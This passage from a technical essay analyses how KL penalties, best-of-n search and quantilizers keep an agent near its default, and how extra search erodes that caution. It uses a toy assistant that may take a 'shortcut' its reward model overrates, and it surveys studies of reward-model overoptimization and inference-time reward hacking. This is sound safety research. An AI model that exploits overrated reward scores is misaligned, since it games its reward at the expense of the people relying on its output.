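If λ reflects how hard it is for the agent to think, more computing power lowers λ and gradually turns the agent into a plain maximizer, so its caution lasts only as long as thinking is hard. If λ instead reflects doubt about the scores, only evidence about the rewards should lower it. A faster processor should make no difference, because speed alone is no evidence that the shortcut is really worth 3.

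A fall in λ also weakens the guarantee on the agent's reward. The guarantee holds when the agent's scores overstate the shortcut by up to 4.6 if λ is 1, but only by up to 2.3 if λ is 0.5. If λ fell because the agent gained computing power, the agent would be guarding against smaller errors even though its scores were no more reliable.

### Searching by rejection sampling

One way to measure how much computing a given λ requires is to count the draws in rejection sampling, a procedure described by Ortega and colleagues in which the agent draws actions from p0 until it accepts one. On any one draw, the chance that the agent draws action a and accepts it is p0(a)·exp((U(a) − U*)/λ), where U* is the highest score available. The average number of draws is one divided by the sum of these chances over all actions.

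At λ = 1, the assistant accepts the shortcut every time it is drawn, accepts "act" 13.5% of the time, and accepts "ask" 5% of the time. Each draw is accepted with probability 0.067, so the assistant needs about 15 draws on average. The last column of the table gives its expected true reward if the shortcut is worth nothing.

| λ | Average draws | "ask" | "shortcut" | True reward if the shortcut is worthless |
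|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 | 0.823 | 0.041 | 0.136 |
| 1 | 14.9 | 0.669 | 0.149 | 0.182 |
| 0.5 | 72.0 | 0.161 | 0.720 | 0.119 |
| 0.25 | 99.6 | 0.001 | 0.996 | 0.003 |
| approaching 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average number of draws never exceeds 100, because an action with default probability 0.01 takes that many on average to appear. An agent with many processors can make the draws in parallel, which shortens the wait but not the total number of draws. Some extra search helps even if the shortcut is worthless, because it also finds "act" more often. The true reward peaks at 0.192 when λ is about 0.79, which takes about 27 draws, and then falls towards zero.

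The logarithm of 14.9 is 2.70, which matches the total cost of deliberation in the derivation of the softmax rule. But if each draw has a fixed cost, softmax uses the draws poorly. If the assistant draws until it gets something other than "ask", it needs 10 draws on average and has an expected score of 1.2, compared with 15 draws and a score of 0.63 for the KL-regularized policy. This simpler rule takes fewer draws even though it diverges more from the default, by 2.30 nats instead of 0.333. An agent with a fixed cost per draw would therefore have no reason to choose by softmax, whatever the price of computing.

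### How fast λ falls

For an agent that does use rejection sampling, the effect of more computing power depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the assistant loses a fixed amount of utility per draw and sets λ to maximize its expected score minus the total loss. When the loss per draw is 0.0319, the best setting is λ = 1. When the loss is 15% smaller, the best setting is λ = 0.5. Once it falls below 0.02, a drop of about 37%, the assistant does best as a plain maximizer, with no caution left. This is because the expected loss from drawing until the shortcut appears is then less than 2, and the shortcut scores 2 more than the next best action.

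Caution declines more gradually in a simulation by Ortega and colleagues, in which an agent searches a million policies with utilities spread between 0 and 1. The number of policies it inspects is roughly proportional to 1/λ, so inspecting twice as many roughly halves λ. Enlarging the set of policies makes no difference as long as the distribution of utilities stays the same.

Caution falls most slowly when the best options are extremely rare under the default, as excellent answers from a language model may be. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the number of draws can then grow as exp(R/λ), where R is the range of the scores, so halving λ squares that number. With a range of 3, exp(R/λ) is about 20 draws at λ = 1, 403 at λ = 0.5 and 163,000 at λ = 0.25. Under these conditions, even a thousandfold increase in computing power would leave noticeable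 caution.

### Best-of-n sampling

A more common way to use extra computing with language models is best-of-n sampling. The developer draws n completions from the model, scores them with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. This procedure has no λ. Increasing n both uses more computing and moves the output further from the default.

To find the size of that departure, suppose that every completion has a different score and a tiny default probability. Let u be a completion's percentile when we rank all completions by score, written as a number between 0 and 1. For a single draw, u is uniform. For the best of n draws it has density n·u^(n−1), and the average of log u is −1/n. The divergence from the default is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)), which is

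log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers have treated it as exact. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, but the formula grows without limit. The table shows the same effect for the assistant.

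| n | "ask" | "shortcut" | KL from default, in nats | Upper bound | True reward if the shortcut is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.039 | 0.218 | 0.636 | 0.304 |
| 16 | 0.185 | 0.149 | 1.441 | 1.835 | 0.666 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.634 | 3.144 | 3.615 | 0.366 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 4.605 | 5.909 | 0.000 |

The divergence levels off at log 100, or about 4.605 nats, once the assistant almost always finds the shortcut. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is accurate when every completion is so improbable that none is likely to come up twice. Even then, doubling the number of samples, n, adds less than 0.7 nats, so the divergence an agent can reach grows only with the logarithm of n.

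A variant called soft best-of-n has separate settings for computing power and caution. It draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(U/λ). As n grows at a fixed λ, its choices approach those of the KL-regularized policy instead of those of the plain maximizer. With λ = 1 and millions of draws, the assistant would still take the shortcut only 15% of the time. More computing power makes an agent bolder without limit only if the procedure has no separate setting for caution.

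### When developers choose λ

In fine-tuning, developers choose λ, and it does not fall when they buy faster hardware. More training brings the model closer to the optimum for the same λ. So the argument that more computing power removes caution, taken literally, does not apply to this coefficient.

Extra computing power can reduce caution when it is used for search after training. Suppose developers fine-tune the assistant with λ = 1, which gives a policy proportional to p0·exp(U). If an operator then applies KL-regularized choice again with λ = 1, using the fine-tuned policy as the default, the result is proportional to p0·exp(2U). This is the policy for λ = 0.5 relative to the original reference model. Best-of-n sampling has a stronger effect. If the operator takes the best of 16 draws from the fine-tuned assistant, the probability of the shortcut rises from 0.149 to 0.925 and the probability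 of "ask" falls to 0.002. This removes most of the caution that the KL penalty produced in training, even though λ is unchanged.

### Experiments with imperfect rewards

Whether this loss of caution does harm depends on the reward model. An agent that picks the highest-scoring of many options tends to pick one whose score is too high, just as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) analyses this bias in beam search, which builds an answer step by step and keeps the highest-scoring partial answers. Best-of-n is the special case with a single step.

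Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the effect measurable. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its verdicts. They then selected the answers that the proxies scored highest and recorded what the large "gold" model made of them. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score followed

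d·(α − β·d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. This rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Larger proxy reward models and more training data both gave higher gold scores. But when Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The point at which further search became harmful depended mainly on the quality of the reward model, as we would expect if caution is a response to unreliable scores.

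Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same rise and fall when they could check the answers directly. They drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and selected among them with a reward model called OASST. They also tested a version that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score. They estimated the uncertainty by training a second network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features, then measuring its prediction error. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

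| Benchmark | Best-of-n: peak | Best-of-n: n = 512 | With penalty: peak | With penalty: n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

In one case, a wordy but wrong answer to a laundry problem scored highest of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model's scores and using the penalty alone to choose the most typical answer worked better than either method in the table, with 22.1% correct at n = 512. Using the reward model's scores there reduced accuracy.

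Huang and colleagues found that the same amount of computing power can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the quality of the reward model. Using OASST to select the best of 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini, another small language model, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to a single draw. Using ARMO-RM, the largest of their four reward models, raised it by 13.1%.

They also explain the pattern mathematically. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on answers drawn from the default, and let C measure how rare good answers are under the default. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss from best-of-n relative to a good policy is at most about

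C/n + ε·√n

up to constants and logarithms. More draws make it likelier that a good answer is among the candidates, but also that a bad answer with an inflated score is. The value of n that balances these effects is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so an eightfold reduction in the reward model's error makes it worth drawing four times as many answers.

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative with a separate coefficient for caution and a chi-squared penalty instead of KL. In their analysis, the best coefficient is proportional to ε/√C, which does not depend on the amount of computing. Once n is large enough, further draws do not weaken the guarantee. On GSM8K, the method turned the 5.6% loss with OASST into a 0.9% gain. With ARMO-RM it gained 12.4%, slightly less than best-of-n. Many of the differences across their tasks were not statistically significant. A developer would also have to estimate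 ε and C or tune the coefficient by trial and error.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, instead tune λ in soft best-of-n. In an artificial test with 60,000 answers, they made the proxy misleading for the top 5% of its scores. From about n = 50, a well-chosen λ gave an average true reward 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. At the best λ, the score and the true reward are uncorrelated among the answers the policy produces, so pushing further towards high scores brings no gain. The developer needs a sample of answers with known true rewards to find this λ, so the level of caution again depends on evidence about the reward.

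Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that is too general. They claim that, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward under best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its score lies between the 50th and 80th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward is then 0.30 at n = 1, 0.39 at n = 2, 0.03 at n = 20 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. The theorem holds if the true reward rises and then falls as the score increases. Otherwise, a developer who sees accuracy falling cannot be sure that it would keep falling. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that best-of-n keeps improving as long as correct answers dominate among the very highest scores.

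None of these programs has its own reason to be cautious, so the experiments cannot show which explanation fits an existing agent. But they show that caution that disappears when search becomes easy is poor protection against a faulty reward model.

### Computing power spent on checking

An agent can also use its computing power to check its scores instead of generating more candidates. The results could justify bolder or more restrained behaviour. If the assistant checks the shortcut and finds that it is worth 0, the probability of taking it falls from 0.149 to 0.009 with λ unchanged.

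Recent work on verification suggests that such checks can justify the computation they require. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a language model judges answers better when it uses a finer scale, repeats its evaluation and considers criteria one at a time, and that better judgements improve best-of-n selection. Repetition averages out random errors but not errors common to every evaluation. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a method that breaks research questions requiring searches of many documents into smaller questions, then checks every candidate answer against them using the evidence found. Accuracy on the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark rose from 49.5% with one sample to 70.0% with 16, and the method's lead over simpler ways of selecting an answer grew with the number of samples.

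Results like these are hard to assign to either reading because the extra computing produced both more candidates and better evidence about them. Gottwald and Braun blur the boundary further by counting data points as a resource, alongside time, samples and simulations. Under their broad definition, an agent that gathers evidence about its rewards is also using more resources to deliberate, so λ can fall under either reading. To separate the two readings, an experimenter would have to increase computing while keeping the evidence fixed.

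Gao and colleagues ran a test of this kind when training their proxy reward models. Training on the same human-style comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but training once on four times as much data improved it substantially.

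## How dividing up the options changes the choice

Whoever lists an agent's options has to decide what counts as one option. That decision can change what the agent does even when the scores, λ and the available computing power stay the same.

With a uniform default and λ = 1, the assistant that can ask, act or take a shortcut chooses the shortcut with probability 0.844. Suppose someone lists "ask" as ten separate actions, one for each phrasing of the same question, and makes the default uniform over all twelve actions. The probability of the shortcut falls to 0.612, and the total probability of asking rises from 0.042 to 0.305. The assistant looks more cautious, although its real options haven't changed. Listing the shortcut ten times instead would raise the shortcut's total probability to 0.982.

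### The red bus and the blue bus

This happens because of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the usual name for Luce's axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. The odds of the shortcut against any one phrasing are about 20 to 1 whether the list contains one phrasing or ten, so the odds of the shortcut against all ten together are about 2 to 1.

The economist Gerard Debreu objected to this consequence in 1960, and it is now known as the red-bus, blue-bus problem. In the version in *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013), a traveller drives half the time and takes the bus half the time. Two nearly empty buses, one red and one blue, run at the same time and offer the same service. A logit model fitted to this traveller gives each bus a probability of one quarter. If the blue bus stops running, the model predicts that she will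 drive two thirds of the time, even though the red bus still offers the same service.

McFadden's random-utility model mistakenly gives the two buses independent random draws. Whatever this traveller likes about the red bus on a given day, she also likes about the blue one, so independent draws give bus travel two chances of a high value when it should have one.

### Dividing the default among the copies

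The problem disappears if the copies share the default probability of the original action. In the usual example, "ask" has a default probability of 0.90. If each of its ten phrasings gets 0.09, their total is still 0.90, and the shortcut's probability stays at 0.149.

This works on both readings of the penalty. Let copy i receive a share s_i of the default probability of some action b, and let t_i be the share of the agent's use of b that goes to that copy. The copies' part of the KL divergence is

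Σ p(b)·t_i·log[p(b)·t_i / (p0(b)·s_i)] = p(b)·log[p(b)/p0(b)] + p(b)·KL(t, s)

The first term on the right is b's contribution before the split. The second term is never negative, and the agent gains nothing by making it positive, because all the copies have the same score. The agent therefore chooses among the copies in their default proportions, which makes the second term zero and leaves the information cost unchanged.

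The adversary gains nothing by subtracting different amounts C_i from the copies. If the agent uses the default proportions, replacing every C_i with their average, Σ s_i·C_i, removes the same amount of reward. It also lowers the adversary's penalty, λ·p0(b)·Σ s_i·exp(C_i/λ), because the average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of the average.

Favouring one copy lowers the agent's guaranteed reward. If the assistant still asks with probability 0.669 but always in the same words, the extra penalty is 0.669·log 10, or 1.54, and its guaranteed reward drops from 0.297 to −1.243.

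Both arguments extend beyond KL. The same convexity step shows that copying an option does not change the choice under any f-divergence, provided that the copies split the original option's default probability between them.

The remedy requires someone to know which options are copies, and to use that knowledge again when an option disappears. Suppose the car has a default probability of one half and each bus one quarter, with equal scores. If the blue bus stops running and we rescale the remaining probabilities, the car gets two thirds, as in the original problem. To keep the car at one half, we have to add the blue bus's quarter to the red bus's. The relative default weights of the car and the red bus then depend on the menu, so the agent's choices across menus violate IIA.

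### Costs that count every listed item

The model of Fudenberg and colleagues has no default to divide, and its cost function is the same for every item on the menu. Nature's cost function is also the same for every item, and Fudenberg and colleagues suggest this may be because Nature does not know the agent's utilities.

With the softmax cost and a single "ask", Nature's bonus for asking, −λ·log p, is 3.17. When "ask" is split into ten phrasings, the agent uses each one less often, so the bonus for each rises to 3.49. An ambiguity-averse agent of this kind responds to relabelling exactly as the uniform softmax agent does, so interpreting the cost as ambiguity aversion does not by itself prevent the way options are divided from changing the choice.

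Fudenberg and colleagues accept that duplicates matter in many contexts, but not all. Counting every item separately is reasonable when the items really differ, as with ten holidays in different countries.

They also mention an extension that makes the effect of menu size adjustable. An agent chooses between a default option and a group of n other items, and choosing from the group carries an extra cost of α·log n. If the n items have the same utility u, and the rest of the cost is the softmax one with λ = 1, the group as a whole is worth

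u + (1 − α)·log n

At α = 0 this is ordinary softmax, in which adding copies of an option makes the group more likely to be chosen. At α = 1 the number of copies makes no difference, because the total cost is the KL divergence from a uniform default within the group. When α is above 1, adding items makes the agent more likely to choose the default option. Fudenberg and colleagues use this to describe "choice overload", in which shoppers are less likely to buy anything when the selection is larger.

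### Choosing a group and then a member

*The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* solves this problem by having the traveller choose first between car and bus, and then between the buses. For an agent with a KL penalty, choosing in two steps gives the same result as a single choice among all the options, if the default probabilities are consistent.

To see why, divide the actions into groups, and write p(G) for the probability of choosing group G and p(a|G) for the probability of action a within it. Then

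p(a)/p0(a) = [p(G)/p0(G)] · [p(a|G)/p0(a|G)]

The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and averaging under p gives

KL(p, p0) = KL between groups + Σ p(G)·KL within G

The agent can therefore solve the problem within each group first. A group's score is the best value the agent can achieve within it after subtracting the penalty, F_G = λ·log Σ p0(a|G)·exp(U(a)/λ).

Suppose the assistant first decides whether to ask or go ahead and then, if it goes ahead, whether to act or take the shortcut. Going ahead has a default probability of 0.10 and, at λ = 1, a group score of 1.494. The assistant goes ahead with probability 0.331 and then takes the shortcut with probability 0.451, so the overall probability of the shortcut is 0.149, the same as when it chooses among all three options at once. This match depends on using the right group score. Scoring the group by its default average, 1.2, would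 change the probability of the shortcut to 0.122, and scoring it by its best member, 3, would change it to 0.311.

Gottwald and Braun call this property additivity under coarse-graining. Engh derives KL from it by making the cost of selecting an item depend on its enrichment factor, the ratio of its share after filtering to its share before. Two rounds of filtering must cost the same as one round with the same result, and only a logarithm allows this, as in Ortega and Braun's proof. For the assistant's shortcut, the enrichment factor is 3.31 in the choice between groups and 4.51 in the choice within the group, and these multiply to 14.9 for the whole choice.

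Other divergences generally lack the property. With chi-squared, the penalty within a group is multiplied by p(G)²/p0(G) instead of p(G). An agent that has shifted towards a group therefore incurs a larger penalty for being selective inside it. The table shows the effect when the assistant's chi-squared penalty also has a coefficient of 1.

| Penalty | "ask", single choice | "ask", group first | "shortcut", single choice | "shortcut", group first |
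|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Chi-squared | 0.846 | 0.842 | 0.024 | 0.030 |

The chi-squared agent is about a quarter more likely to take the shortcut if it decides in two stages, so to predict its behaviour we need to know the order of its decisions as well as its options.

### Duplicates when attention is costly

A rationally inattentive agent chooses its own default, so it handles duplicate options correctly without anyone having to divide the default between them. If the red and blue buses have the same utility in every state, the value of a default depends only on the total probability it gives the two buses. Adding the blue bus therefore leaves the probability of every other option unchanged, and the agent may split its bus journeys between the colours in any way.

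The agent also responds when options are only partly similar. Suppose a train is worth 1/2 for certain, and each of two buses is equally likely to be fast, and worth 1, or slow, and worth 0. At λ = 0.4, the agent takes the train half the time if the two buses always have the same speed, about 15% of the time if their speeds are independent, and never if exactly one of them is fast. When the buses differ, it is worth the effort to find out which one is better.

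Under Shannon's measure, however, the agent cannot learn about a shared feature at a lower information cost than about each option separately. Fosgerau and colleagues allow for this by using generalized entropies, and Bloedel and colleagues do something similar for groups of states with a nested version of Shannon entropy.

In Engh's model, by contrast, copies attract choice. A shopper sees a number of labels and does not know what lies behind each one. The share of a characteristic in the surroundings is the number of labels that carry it divided by the total number of labels. If one plan is better than another by the same amount c in every state, the odds in its favour are

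[d(better)/d(worse)]·exp(c/(η·λ))

where η is again the price of filtering relative to sorting. The table gives the probability of ending up with the worse plan when c = λ = 1.

| η | Worse plan behind 1 of 2 labels | Worse plan behind 9 of 10 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.768 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.549 |
| 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.142 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shopper never knowingly chooses the worse plan but may still end up with it, because screening it out completely would take more effort than it is worth. The screening also gets harder as the plan becomes more common.

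Engh concludes from this that shops and comparison sites should show an option more often if people choose it more often than they come across it. With η = 0.5 and two labels, shoppers choose the better plan 88% of the time although it makes up half of what they see. If the site raises that plan's share to 88%, the shopper's utility after information costs rises from 0.717 to 0.946, on a scale where the better plan is worth 1 and the worse plan 0. The site can apply this rule without knowing the shopper's utilities or information costs.

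The number of plans on a site is therefore a poor guide to how much choice it offers, since removing a plan reduces variety only if it is the last of its kind. Models that draw each plan's features independently can make the number of plans hard to distinguish from their variety. With two plans, each equally likely to have high or low coverage, half of all possible menus contain two identical plans, and research cannot help the shopper choose between them. If getting the right coverage is worth 1, perfect information is worth 1/4 on average in that model, compared with 1/2 when the menu always contains one plan of each kind.

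The two explanations of the penalty also have different implications for the default when one option appears under several labels. If the default reflects how much the agent trusts each score, giving an option ten labels should not raise its total weight in the default, because all ten share any flaw the option has. If the default is the starting point of a search, ten labels may make the option easier to find. An experimenter could compare people who must search for the option with people who already know that its ten labels are equivalent. If duplicating the option led only the first group to choose it more often, that would fit an information cost, though the change would be in the default, not in λ.

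### Continuous actions

With a continuous action, such as a speed or a steering angle, changing the scale has the same effect as dividing up a list of options differently. The entropy bonus becomes −∫ p(x)·log p(x) dx, which depends on the variable x chosen to describe the action.

A controller must choose a speed between 60 and 120 kilometres an hour for a 120-kilometre journey, and every speed has the same utility. If it maximizes entropy over speeds, it exceeds 90 kilometres an hour with probability 1/2. If its designers instead describe the choice by travel time, between one and two hours, it spreads its probability evenly over times and exceeds 90 with probability 1/3. The change of description multiplies the weight on each speed v by a factor proportional to 1/v². At λ = 1, this favours the slowest speed over the fastest as much as an extra 1.39 units of utility would.

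A KL penalty avoids this because switching from speed to time multiplies p and p0 by the same factor at each point, which leaves their ratio unchanged. The designers still have to choose a default, but the penalty is the same whether they describe that default in terms of speed or time.

Changing only the units usually leaves the best policy unchanged. Switching from metres to centimetres, for example, adds the same amount, log 100 or about 4.6 nats, to the entropy of every policy. The change does matter if the designers adjust λ to hold entropy at a target, because the same target then corresponds to a different amount of randomness.

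### Tokens, answers and meanings

The problem is much larger for language models, because almost any answer can be written in many ways. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and we can measure the model's divergence from the reference model over tokens, whole answers or meanings.

Choosing an answer token by token amounts to choosing a group of possible answers, then a smaller group within it, and so on. By the grouping property, the KL divergence over whole token sequences equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the answers that the trained model writes. The same average per token therefore gives a larger total for a longer answer. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 0.1 nats over 10 tokens and 10 nats over 1,000. Developers who penalize the average per token in effect use a smaller λ for longer answers.

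Meanings form larger groups, so the same property gives

KL over answers = KL over meanings + average KL over wordings within each meaning

A small divergence over answers guarantees a small divergence over meanings, but not the reverse. A change in house style can move a model many nats from its reference without changing what its answers mean.

If the reward depends only on meaning, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's mix of wordings within each meaning, so the number of possible wordings doesn't affect the choice between meanings. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus can shift the choice heavily toward meanings that can be worded in more ways. If the assistant could ask in 1,000 ways but act or take the shortcut in only one way each, the bonus would cut the probability of the shortcut from 0.844 to 0.020.

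Restrictions on wording can still change what a KL-regularized model does. Suppose a style rule allows only one of the assistant's ten phrasings for "ask", while the reference model still uses all ten equally. The default weight of asking falls from 0.90 to 0.09. Under the assistant's best policy, the probability of asking then falls from 0.669 to 0.168, and the probability of taking the shortcut rises from 0.149 to 0.375. The developers could prevent this by applying the same rule to the reference model.

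Reward models can score wording incorrectly as well as substance, and penalizing changes in wording as well as meaning limits the damage. Suppose one in every hundred wordings of "ask" wrongly scores 5 instead of 0. With the usual KL penalty over answers, the assistant asks with probability 0.833 and uses the overrated wording in 60% of those cases. With a penalty over meanings alone, it can switch to that wording without penalty, so it asks more than 99% of the time and always uses the overrated wording.

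## Information costs and penalties other than Shannon's

KL divergence is one of many penalties that keep an agent near its default. Other penalties lead to different rules for turning scores into probabilities, and these rules differ most for rare, high-scoring actions.

### Three ways to reweight the default

Let w(a) = p(a)/p0(a), the factor by which the agent multiplies the default probability of action a. An f-divergence penalty is then λ·Σ p0(a)·f(w(a)), where f is convex and f(1) = 0. At the best policy, a little extra probability must be worth the same on every action the agent uses, so

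U(a) − λ·f′(w(a)) = ν

where f′ is the slope of f and ν is the same for all of these actions. For KL we can take f(w) = w·log w − w + 1. Its slope is log w, which gives the familiar exponential rule w(a) = exp((U(a) − ν)/λ). For a chi-squared penalty with f(w) = (w − 1)²/2, the slope is w − 1 and the rule is

w(a) = max{0, 1 + (U(a) − ν)/λ}

The score now enters linearly, with a floor at zero because probabilities cannot be negative. Until an action reaches the floor, ν is simply the average score under the default. For the assistant that can ask, act or take a shortcut, that average is 0.12, so at λ = 1 the shortcut gets 0.01 × 3.88, or 0.039. (The factor of one half makes chi-squared and KL nearly equal for small changes of policy. The earlier comparison of one-stage and two-stage choice left it out, so its figures correspond to λ = 2 here.)

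Quantilization replaces the gradual penalty with a cap. Here f is zero up to w = 1/q and infinite beyond it, so the agent can multiply any default probability by at most 1/q. Its best policy raises the highest-scoring actions to the cap, which means sampling from the top fraction q of the default. If several options tie at the cut-off, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their default probabilities. With q = 0.1, the assistant's top tenth consists of the shortcut and "act", which get probabilities 0.1 and 0.9.

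The table shows how the three agents respond when all scores are multiplied by k, with λ = 1 and q = 0.1.

| Stakes k | KL: "ask" | KL: "shortcut" | Chi-squared: "ask" | Chi-squared: "shortcut" | Quantilizer: "ask" | Quantilizer: "shortcut" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.669 | 0.149 | 0.792 | 0.039 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.161 | 0.720 | 0.684 | 0.068 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.968 | 0.576 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.10 |
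| 10 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.280 | 0 | 0.10 |

The chi-squared agent stops asking at about k = 8.3 but takes the shortcut every time only once k reaches 50. The quantilizer uses only the ranking of the actions, so the stakes don't affect its choices. It is also the least cautious of the three if we judge by default behaviour, since it never asks.

The same λ can give penalties of different strength under different costs. The chi-squared agent needs λ of about 0.207 to take the shortcut with probability 0.149, as the KL agent does. It then asks with probability 0.378, compared with 0.669 under KL, and acts with probability 0.473. The linear rule for chi-squared spreads the extra probability over moderately good actions, while the exponential rule for KL concentrates it on the best one. Doubling the stakes then raises the probability of the shortcut to 0.274 under chi-squared and 0.720 under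 KL.

### What the adversary pays

By the same convex duality as for KL, each of these penalties equals the damage done by an adversary who subtracts C(a) from each score, minus a charge of λ·Σ p0(a)·f*(C(a)/λ), where f* is the conjugate of f. Brekelmans and colleagues derive this result for the α-divergences, a family that approaches KL as α approaches 1 and gives this chi-squared penalty at α = 2. For the quantilizer, the charge is p0(a)/q per unit subtracted, and raising a score does not reduce it. The table gives the charge for lowering only the shortcut's score.

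| Amount subtracted | KL, λ = 1 | Chi-squared, λ = 1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.191 | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 220 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

KL penalizes the adversary so heavily for an error of 10 that the agent hardly guards against it. The chi-squared penalty is low enough for the adversary to choose such an error, which is why the agent uses the shortcut so little. If the score overstates the shortcut by 10, the chi-squared agent is guaranteed at least −0.40, compared with −5.10 for the better of the two KL bounds. The chi-squared bound is the penalized objective minus the adversary's penalty.

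Here is what each policy would really earn if one score were wrong.

| True rewards | KL | Chi-squared | Quantilizer | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores all correct | 0.630 | 0.286 | 1.200 | 0.120 |
| Shortcut worth 0 | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| Shortcut worth −7 | −0.863 | −0.102 | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| "Act" worth −2 | 0.084 | −0.222 | −1.500 | −0.150 |

The quantilizer does well when the shortcut is faulty because the cap limits the shortcut's probability to one tenth. It does very badly when "act" is faulty because it has put nine tenths of its probability there. KL does best in that case, partly because it puts more probability on the shortcut, whose score is correct.

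Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers for situations in which the utility function omits something important. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of a maximizer that must make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. If the default strategies do hidden harm averaging h, a quantilizer's hidden harm averages at most h/q, whatever form the harm takes. This protection requires a fairly safe default, and it weakens over long tasks if the cap applies to each step separately. With q = 0.9 at each of 50 steps, a sequence of actions can become 194 times as likely as under the default.

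### A cap on draws and a cap on harm

Quantilization also has an information-cost reading, and a more literal one than KL has. Suppose an agent can find actions only by drawing them from its default, at a cost of c per draw. If it makes N draws on average, action a turns up N·p0(a) times on average, so the agent can't choose a with a higher probability than that. Conversely, rejection sampling reaches any policy whose largest w is N in an average of N draws. The agent's problem is therefore to maximize

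Σ p(a)·U(a) − c·max w

A developer may know that the default's hidden harm averages at most h but not which actions cause it. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the action whose probability the agent has increased most, so the policy's average harm is h·max w. The developer's objective is then the same formula with h in place of c.

The assistant's best policy is to take the shortcut every time if this coefficient is below 0.02, quantilize with q = 0.1 if it is between 0.02 and 0.12, and keep the default if it is higher. Both readings now refer to something measurable, since an engineer could time a draw and an auditor could estimate the harm done by default behaviour. Faster hardware would lower c without changing h.

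Best-of-n sampling also multiplies each default probability by at most n, but it uses its draws less efficiently. When all completions have different scores and tiny probabilities, the best of ten is on average at the 91st percentile of the default, compared with the 95th for a quantilizer with q = 0.1, which also needs ten draws on average. Sampling from the quantilizer this way requires an estimate of the cut-off score. Training a model to act as a quantilizer is harder, and is an open problem according to a reply on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

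### Costs that depend on beliefs

Hébert and Woodford (2018), in *Information Costs and Sequential Information Sampling*, question whether the theorems used to justify mutual information apply to attention. Those theorems assume that a sender can encode many independent messages together before the recipient decodes any of them, but a person usually has to act on one problem without waiting for the rest. Laboratory subjects also respond less to incentives than the Shannon model predicts.

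Caplin and colleagues keep the feature that makes Shannon's cost easy to work with. They define the cost of learning as the average of a convex function T of the agent's beliefs after learning, minus its value before. They call such costs posterior-separable, and uniformly posterior-separable if T is the same for every prior. Mutual information is the case in which T is the negative of Shannon entropy. In their running example, an agent starts out thinking two states equally likely. It ends up 80% confident in the first state a quarter of the time, and 40% confident otherwise. The mutual information is 0.063 nats. If T is instead the sum of squared probabilities, which corresponds to a version of Tsallis entropy, the cost is 0.060.

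The two costs are close here but imply different responses to rewards. If an agent earns r for correctly guessing which of two equally likely states has occurred, its accuracy under the quadratic cost is 1/2 + r/(4λ), which rises linearly with r until it reaches 1. With Shannon's cost, accuracy follows a logistic curve that never reaches 1.

Caplin and colleagues also prove that Shannon's cost is the only uniformly posterior-separable cost under which merging or splitting states with identical payoffs never changes behaviour. They call this property invariance under compression and describe it as an ideal form of limited attention, in which only the probabilities of payoffs matter.

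### States that look alike

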